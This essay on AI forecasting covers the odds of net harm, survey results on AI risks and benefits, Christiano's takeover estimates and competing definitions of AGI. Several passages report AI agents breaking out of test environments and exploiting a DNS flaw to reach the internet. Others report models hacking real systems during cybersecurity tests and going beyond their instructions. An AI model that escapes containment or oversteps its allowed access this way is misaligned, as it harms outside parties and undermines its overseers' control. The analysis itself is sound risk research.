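The probability of net harm given AGI also depends on how soon the harm would follow. If AGI arrived in December 2039, and the harm depended on companies adopting it over ten years, it could hardly do net harm by the end of 2040. But it might do net harm by then if the danger was that AGI would escape human control within months.

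Real disputes have the same two parts. When Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, in November 2026, their main disagreement was over whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, and that people need a serious plan in either case. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. How future AIs would treat people affects the chance of harm given AGI, and we can't learn that from a forecast of capability.

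The AI 2027 scenario, which has two endings, is another example. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which companies keep racing. They then started from roughly the same premises and wrote a more hopeful one in which the companies slow down. In both, AI reaches much the same abilities at much the same time until people make different decisions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

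Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted AI 2027 to be accurate, but they also hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Unlike the prediction of an eclipse, their forecast can change the events it describes, and it will be wrong if enough people steer.

In September 2026 there were signs that people were steering the course of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that this followed widely shared warnings from former researchers, several resignations, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their test environments.

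Soon afterwards, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). News of the pause came within hours of the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Two days later OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security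 concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

OpenAI stopped because of things its models had done rather than because of forecasts, though the earlier warnings may have made stopping easier. An 11-day pause at one company will barely move a date for AGI. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping, and that the companies preferred to talk about "pacing". President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

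In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The pause had already shown that this assumption could become false, though it hadn't made it false. A company that has stopped once knows how to do it again, and OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".

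The pause may have affected the chance of harm more than the date of AGI. OpenAI resumed training in environments cut off from the internet, with stronger controls against unauthorised access. If those controls work, they make an AI of a given ability less likely to do damage and delay it by a few days at most. Anna's 5% and Ben's 50% are partly guesses about how many such precautions people will take, and people may take more if a forecast frightens them.

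Warnings are hard to judge afterwards. If a warning leads to precautions that prevent a disaster, it looks like a false alarm. No disaster follows a mistaken warning either, so people who gave a warning can't claim to have prevented one without showing what the precautions stopped.

Forecasts can also bring about the thing they predict. A government that expects superintelligence soon may decide to race to build it. In Narayanan's example, people who believe that AI will replace all their skills within a few years may rush to get rich instead of learning anything. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, the forecast will have harmed them even though it was false, because they will have missed what he thinks could be the best time in history to build those skills.

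### Whether early arrival is more dangerous

Anna, Ben and Clara each gave a single chance of harm given AGI, regardless of when it arrives. But if an early AGI is more dangerous than a late one, people who disagree about the date also have reason to disagree about the consequences. Clara expects AGI later than Ben does. If she thinks the extra time will make it safer and lowers her chance of harm given AGI from 50% to 30%, her overall chance of net harm through AGI falls to 6%. Ben's estimate is then five times hers instead of three times.

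The main reason to think general intelligence would be worse if it arrived early is that people would be less ready for it. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for making one if it is trained soon. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have proposed a policy for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, they think this is necessary to stop the disruption from outweighing the benefits.

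Waiting also has dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) separates dangers that build up each year, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, from the one-off danger of creating the first superintelligence. Delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but it also leaves people exposed to the other dangers for longer without an aligned superintelligence to protect them. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, and that each year of research would reduce this by about one percentage point. On those figures, delay is worthwhile as long as the other existential risks total less than about 1% a year. Natural risks are only about 0.0001% a year, so the case for hurrying depends on man-made dangers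 such as engineered diseases.

Bostrom gets a very different answer by asking what is best for people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it might stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so superintelligence would slightly raise life expectancy even if it carried a 97% risk of immediate death. This is a result about averages, and few people would accept the gamble for themselves, let alone for everyone else.

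When Bostrom allows for waiting, the result depends on how fast the technology gets safer. A simplified version of the model shows why. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, d the amount by which another year of work would reduce p, and m a person's yearly chance of dying of something else. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by d. But the person may die during that year, and so miss a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile if, roughly,

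d > m × (1 − p).

If people have 40 years left on average and their yearly chance of death is constant, that chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. With McAleese's guesses of 50% for p and one percentage point for d, the right-hand side is 1.25%. This is more than 1%, so people alive today should want the launch at once. If research removed two points of risk a year instead, they should wait about 15 years, until the risk had fallen to 20%. If only the 0.0001% natural extinction risk counts against waiting, they should wait even if research removes just one point a year.

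McAleese's figures for AI therefore support hurrying if we count ordinary deaths, and waiting if we count only the end of humanity. They also depend heavily on d, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because a person then cares less about the extra centuries of life. The exception is when life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now.

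The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom has in mind, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. If he is right about the timing and size of the danger, rushing would shorten his life by years.

The time gained by a delay also has to be useful. Bostrom suggests that it may be best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. One reason for pausing late is that researchers learn most from systems like the ones they will have to make safe. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but told Wiblin that a moratorium could backfire if companies kept stockpiling computer chips, or if many of them advanced to just below the permitted limit and were ready to race when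 it was lifted. He also thinks a long moratorium could become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest in breaking it.

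## What forecasters expect AI to cost and to give

Three rounds of the LEAP survey in spring and summer 2026 come closest to a forecast of whether AI will do more good than harm overall. The first covered whether AI would be good or bad for the United States, the second covered major risks, and the third covered benefits.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May, most experts and superforecasters expected AI's overall effect over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, while fewer than half of the public did. The Institute also asked how AI would affect particular human abilities.

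| Share who expect that... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

These are shares of people, so someone barely persuaded counts as much as someone nearly certain. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them expect AI to be good for the country and bad for relationships, so they don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

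Panelists also raised their forecasts of AI's importance over nine months. They used a ten-point scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that measures how much a technology affects society, whether for good or bad. Electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

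### The risks

In the second round, in May and June, panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the median expert's 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Panelists most often imagined cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

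The public thinks such an event is much less likely than experts do, but is also less hopeful about AI overall. These views are compatible, because an event of this size could happen while AI was doing a great deal of good. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, but few people would conclude from it that aviation does more harm than good.

The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's estimates under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

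| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast in each row applies only if its scenario happens. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and treated every other outcome as slow progress, would put the risk by 2100 at 4%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

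The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. Panelists who expected a later restriction argued that companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

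Some harms would grow even if AI progressed slowly. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so about half the increase expected with rapid progress would occur even with slow progress. Political outcomes seem to depend more on the pace of AI progress. If it is rapid, the median expert puts the chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%.

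Another group of experts was much gloomier about the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of these risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills at least 50 people, a much lower threshold.

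The two results are compatible if the 18 risks mostly describe the same few disasters. One cyberattack, for instance, could belong to several categories. The Delphi experts may also have counted gradual losses, such as those from unemployment, that wouldn't qualify as an event in LEAP. If neither explanation is enough, at least one of the groups is badly wrong. The Delphi experts did expect practical safety measures to help, leaving only five risks above 10%, among them cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power.

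### The benefits

In June and July the LEAP panel considered how AI might benefit people. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are poor. Others thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

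The same experts expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. They expect rapid progress to also raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050. Developing economies would grow at close to 6%, not far above their recent rate of 4.4%. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and so take away the means by which poorer countries have escaped poverty.

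Panelists also predicted how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median answer for 2026 was about $450, or $5,400 a year. At that rate, fewer than 19 million users would get $100 billion of value from AI in a year, enough to offset the financial damage from one of the harm events in the previous round. But panelists noted that a minority of heavy users raise the average. And as with TikTok, people may put a high price on a tool partly because everyone around them has it.

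The panel doesn't expect any of this to make people much happier with their lives. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average, now 5.44, has barely moved in over a decade. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly. Panelists pointed out that the financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the average either. Judged by life satisfaction alone, AI would bring little benefit to weigh against its risks.

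### Comparing the risks with the benefits

Both rounds included forecasts of deaths, which can be roughly compared. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. A catastrophe that killed exactly 10% of the roughly 8 billion people alive would kill 800 million, so the four extra percentage points of risk amount to 32 million expected deaths. In the forecasts, rapid progress also prevents 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050. If that number grew steadily from zero in 2030, the total prevented would be about 12 million. On these assumptions, rapid progress would cause nearly three times as many expected deaths as it prevented.

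Counting longer lives as a benefit gives the opposite answer. The experts expect rapid progress to add eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If each victim lost 40 years, the added risk would shorten the average life by about four months. They also expect rapid progress to add ten years to American life expectancy, and a gain of even one year for everyone in the world would outweigh that loss.

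But "more than 10%" could mean human extinction. The average loss would then be about three years, more than one year but less than ten, and there would be no later generations to enjoy the longer lives. The result therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe is, how widely the medical gains spread and whether people not yet born count. The panel's published medians settle none of these. The medians also come from separate questions, and the expert with the median view on catastrophe may be far from the median on life expectancy.

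### Optimists who fear extinction

Grace and colleagues asked the AI researchers in ESPAI what they expect from machines that outdo people at every task. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

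A researcher can believe that AI will probably turn out well and still expect it to do net harm on average. Imagine one who gives a 30% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 15% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to extinction. The two good outcomes together are more than four times as likely as the two bad ones, and this researcher counts as an optimist in the survey. Suppose we score the first four outcomes as 10, 2, 0 and −2. They contribute 3.6 to the average, and a 5% chance of extinction cancels this out if extinction scores −72. If the researcher thinks extinction is worse than that, they should expect net harm on average.

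People who have thought about AI for years also hold both views. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He focuses on the risks because he thinks they are all that stands between humanity and a "fundamentally positive future". According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan he recommends for delaying superintelligence. Their account includes a comparison to Russian roulette, which has similar odds. In the plan's scenario, the economy also grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse, and he could still consider it a terrible gamble.

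The median ESPAI respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. AI Impacts stresses that differently worded questions about extinction also produced medians of about 5%, except for one that produced 10%. The result therefore isn't an accident of phrasing, but individual answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of chatbots, reports that on one version of the question the middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%.

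The answers are also somewhat inconsistent as a group. When asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment because people couldn't control AI, 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%. Only 47% did so when asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, even though this broader category can't be less likely. Different people answered each version, so individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves.

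Forecasters with strong records were much less worried than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years, though, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

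The ESPAI figures are also three years old. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from researchers changing their minds.

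### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave some of the most alarming recent estimates in November 2026, first in lectures in Toronto and then in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. His estimates are probabilities of different events, over different periods and under different conditions.

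| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | Maybe 1 in 3 |
| Misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage | One year | None stated | Maybe 20% |
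| AI takeover | Three years | Developers build AI as fast as they can and take no proactive steps | About 50% |

Several of these figures are consistent with each other. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Half of one in three is about 17%, but his overall figure is lower, at around 10%, because it allows for companies slowing down. The 20% figure is higher because it also covers damage short of a takeover.

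A forecast's conditions can easily get lost when others report it. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), Wilkins wrote that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the fastest trajectory, with developers building AI in the easiest way they can. His forecast also covered three years, not about one, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

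Other researchers' estimates are just as hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, apparently without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects these figures, notes that they rest on different assumptions. Williams's estimate may be the highest mainly because it excludes futures with regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

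Christiano is far more worried than the LEAP panel, whose median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. Timing may matter too, since there was a summer of security incidents between the panel's forecast and Christiano's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results are reasons to expect powerful AI soon, but they are little evidence of whether people would lose control of it.

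Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. He concedes that few people agree.

### What the public thinks

Members of the public are more pessimistic about AI than the people who build or study it, but how pessimistic varies widely by survey. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 10% of the public and 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17% of the public and 56% of experts were favourable. In LEAP, 42% of the public expected a positive effect over 20 years. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, so much of the variation between surveys probably comes from differences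 in the questions and in who answered them.

Many Americans also worry that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In a September 2026 poll, taken after several AI researchers had issued public warnings, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). "Moderate risk" is a weaker claim than "likely", so the higher number doesn't show that fear has grown.

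People who call AI helpful are usually thinking of how it recently helped them, while those who fear extinction are thinking of what it might later do to everyone. We can't infer from either opinion how the same person would weigh those benefits against that risk.

### The record of 2026

The harms and benefits of the year's events are no easier to add up than those in the forecasts. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano are a clear benefit because they add to what people know. But nobody can yet say what most of them are worth, and mathematicians might have found some of them without AI.

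The harms include security incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies in July.

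The immediate damage from such an incident may be small, perhaps the cost of cleaning up a few computers. It matters mostly as evidence about later systems. Someone who counts only damage already done would give it little weight, while Yudkowsky and his co-authors would treat it as a warning of something far worse. Forecasters can legitimately count it both as a harm and as a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a future catastrophe, but only if they keep the two separate.

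The same AI ability can also do both harm and good. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that in March Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April the company launched Project Glasswing to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. If the project works, its benefit will be attacks that never happen, which nobody can count. The FBI's $21 billion total for 2025, by contrast, looks precise but includes a great deal of crime that didn't involve AI.

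None of these surveys or polls includes a question about the year when AI's harms will overtake its benefits, and none of the personal forecasts gives such a year. LEAP could ask about it as it does about AGI, by having panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that AI is doing the United States more harm than good. The answer would be a forecast of the panel's opinion, and each panelist would still have to decide which harms and benefits to count.

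## What counts as general intelligence

Forecasters who date AGI must also decide what counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Four months before these statements, the median expert on the LEAP panel had expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The panel's question used a long and demanding definition of AGI, so Huang and that expert may not disagree about any fact.

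### The milestones behind the dates

ESPAI has two milestones with similar definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Taken literally, both include physical work, so they require robots that can wire a house or operate on a patient. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so either milestone could arrive even if no employer bought the machines.

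Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2020 report by Cotra used the term for AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found that some writers use a lower threshold and would count a modest reorganisation of industries, including effects AI already has. An AI could be transformative without being general if it were good enough at a few valuable things, while a general AI that nobody used would not be transformative.

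LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as AI helps workers improve. The Forecasting Research Institute isn't entirely consistent about how well the system must perform. A footnote to its results describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

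Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a list of tests for general AI, which are summarised in a comment on another forecasting question, *In what year will we have AGI*. The AI must pass a long conversation test with informed judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from instructions written for people. It must also average 90% on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, with no score below 75%, and solve 90% of the programming problems in a set called APPS on the first try. A single unified system must do all of this, so a developer can't combine four specialised systems. The site also has an easier milestone, weakly general AI, which is the subject of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In late October 2025, its forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033.

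The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. One of them, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), must be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff made up entirely of people who match an AI company's best researcher, while using at most 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to take over all of the company's coding, using at most 5% of its computing power.

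Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. More exactly, the project requires that the AI be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company today. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power, but it needn't do them all at the same time.

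*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* earlier described this milestone as requiring an AI to be twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The post first said "2x cheaper", but an AI that good would push wages down and the price of computing up until the two were similar. One critic replied that people aren't obsolete at a job they can do for a fifth of the price. The critic also pointed out that some engineers know things about their plant that no AI would know on its first day, so an AI that could learn the job in a month would fail the definition even if it beat people at everything important. The post's author now sets aside such narrow experience.

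| Milestone | Needs robots? | Cost limit | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than people | Nothing |
| FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than people | Nothing |
| Transformative AI | Not necessarily | None | People use it enough to change the economy |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Five times human cost | It is on sale, and most of the panel agrees |
| Metaculus's general AI | Yes, for the model car | None | Public tests and an announcement |
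| SAR | No | 1% of a company's computing power | Nothing |
| TED-AI | No | Half of US AI computing power for a tenth of remote jobs | Nothing |

### Three hard cases

One hypothetical AI system proves famous theorems but can't keep a project going for a month. A second does all desk work as well as the best people, but at fifty times the cost. A third could replace every worker for less money, but nobody has adopted it.

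| Milestone | Theorem prover | Costly desk worker | Unused replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | No | Yes |
| FAOL | No | No | Yes |
| Transformative AI | Very unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| LEAP's AGI | No | No | Only if it is on sale and the panel agrees |
| Metaculus's general AI | Possibly | Possibly | Only if someone tests it publicly |
| SAR | No | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it needs little enough computing power |
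| TED-AI | No | No | Yes, if it needs little enough computing power |

Metaculus's definition is the easiest for the theorem prover to meet because none of the Metaculus tests takes a month. If the system could also hold a conversation, pass the exams and build the model car, it would count as general AI. LEAP counts tasks, so an AI that failed only at long projects might still reach 90% in many occupations. But LEAP's definition covers every occupation, including that of some managers who do little except run long projects.

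The costly desk worker fails most definitions on price alone. To count as a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would have to fit fifty times the researchers' pay into 1% of the company's computing budget, so the company would have to spend 5,000 times as much on computing as on researchers. It would also fail as TED-AI. If a tenth of remote jobs is 5 million jobs paying $100,000 each, replacing those workers at fifty times their pay would cost $25 trillion a year, many times what the whole country spends on AI computing. Metaculus and OpenAI set no cost limit in their definitions. Planned Obsolescence quotes OpenAI's as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If most valuable work is desk work, OpenAI could declare AGI even if almost no one could afford to use the system.

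If an AI system could replace human workers but went unused, a forecaster of HLMI could say the milestone had been reached while a forecaster of transformative AI said it had not. If the law kept such a system off the market for 30 years, HLMI would arrive 30 years before transformative AI. A company that kept the system for its own use would also delay AGI as LEAP defines it, but the system might have met the definition of TED-AI on the day its training finished.

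### Where the public models of late 2026 stand

Public models resemble the theorem prover, though they are better at long projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that by March 2026 these models could complete some software projects that would take a person at least a month, succeeding about half the time and costing roughly as much as a person would. The estimate applied only to work whose results are easy to check. The projects they could complete nine times out of ten were much shorter.

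AGI Society compiled Astra's results in September. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), which tests work at a command line. These tests don't sample everyday office work, so the scores don't translate directly into LEAP's 90% of tasks. Still, a system that fails more than a quarter of the tasks in a computer-use test is unlikely to beat strong professionals in every desk job. That also rules out TED-AI. HLMI and FAOL are further off because they require physical work as well.

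In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, so they evidently didn't think one existed yet. Metaculus's exams should be easy for a model that can do research mathematics, so the remaining requirements are the adversarial conversation and the model car. AI may already be transformative in the weakest sense, but it hasn't had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

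The rule about a unified system mattered that same September, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Astra then formalised and checked the proof. Of the two models, the public could use only Astra, though an observer might credit "OpenAI's AI" with both abilities.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything people asked of them. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. By that standard, AGI is several years old. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less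 reading, and that today's models don't qualify. A model could take over every office job and still not meet his standard.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The clearest evidence that wording changes the dates researchers give comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its median date was 69 years later.

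Grace and colleagues put the HLMI question to 1,714 people and the FAOL question to 774 others, so no respondent contradicted themselves. They assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average. The most likely cause of the gap is therefore the questions themselves. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not limited to one year's results.

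The questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and collapses. Before answering, the FAOL group also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate, they may well have given later dates for automating all jobs.

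In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two further explanations. People may imagine physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated count somewhat against the first explanation. The most common were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49). If respondents had been thinking mainly of physical labour, we might expect more of them to have named manual jobs such as plumbing. But they may have chosen computing and science because AI researchers find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job.

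The researchers say they don't know which explanation is right. They could find out by giving some of the FAOL group the assumption about science and letting others skip the examples. The statistics may also exaggerate the gap. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years away, so the later part of their curve comes from the analysts' fitting. The predicted wait for HLMI was twice as long with one question format as with the other, depending on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. That can't explain the gap, because both groups were split evenly between the two formats.

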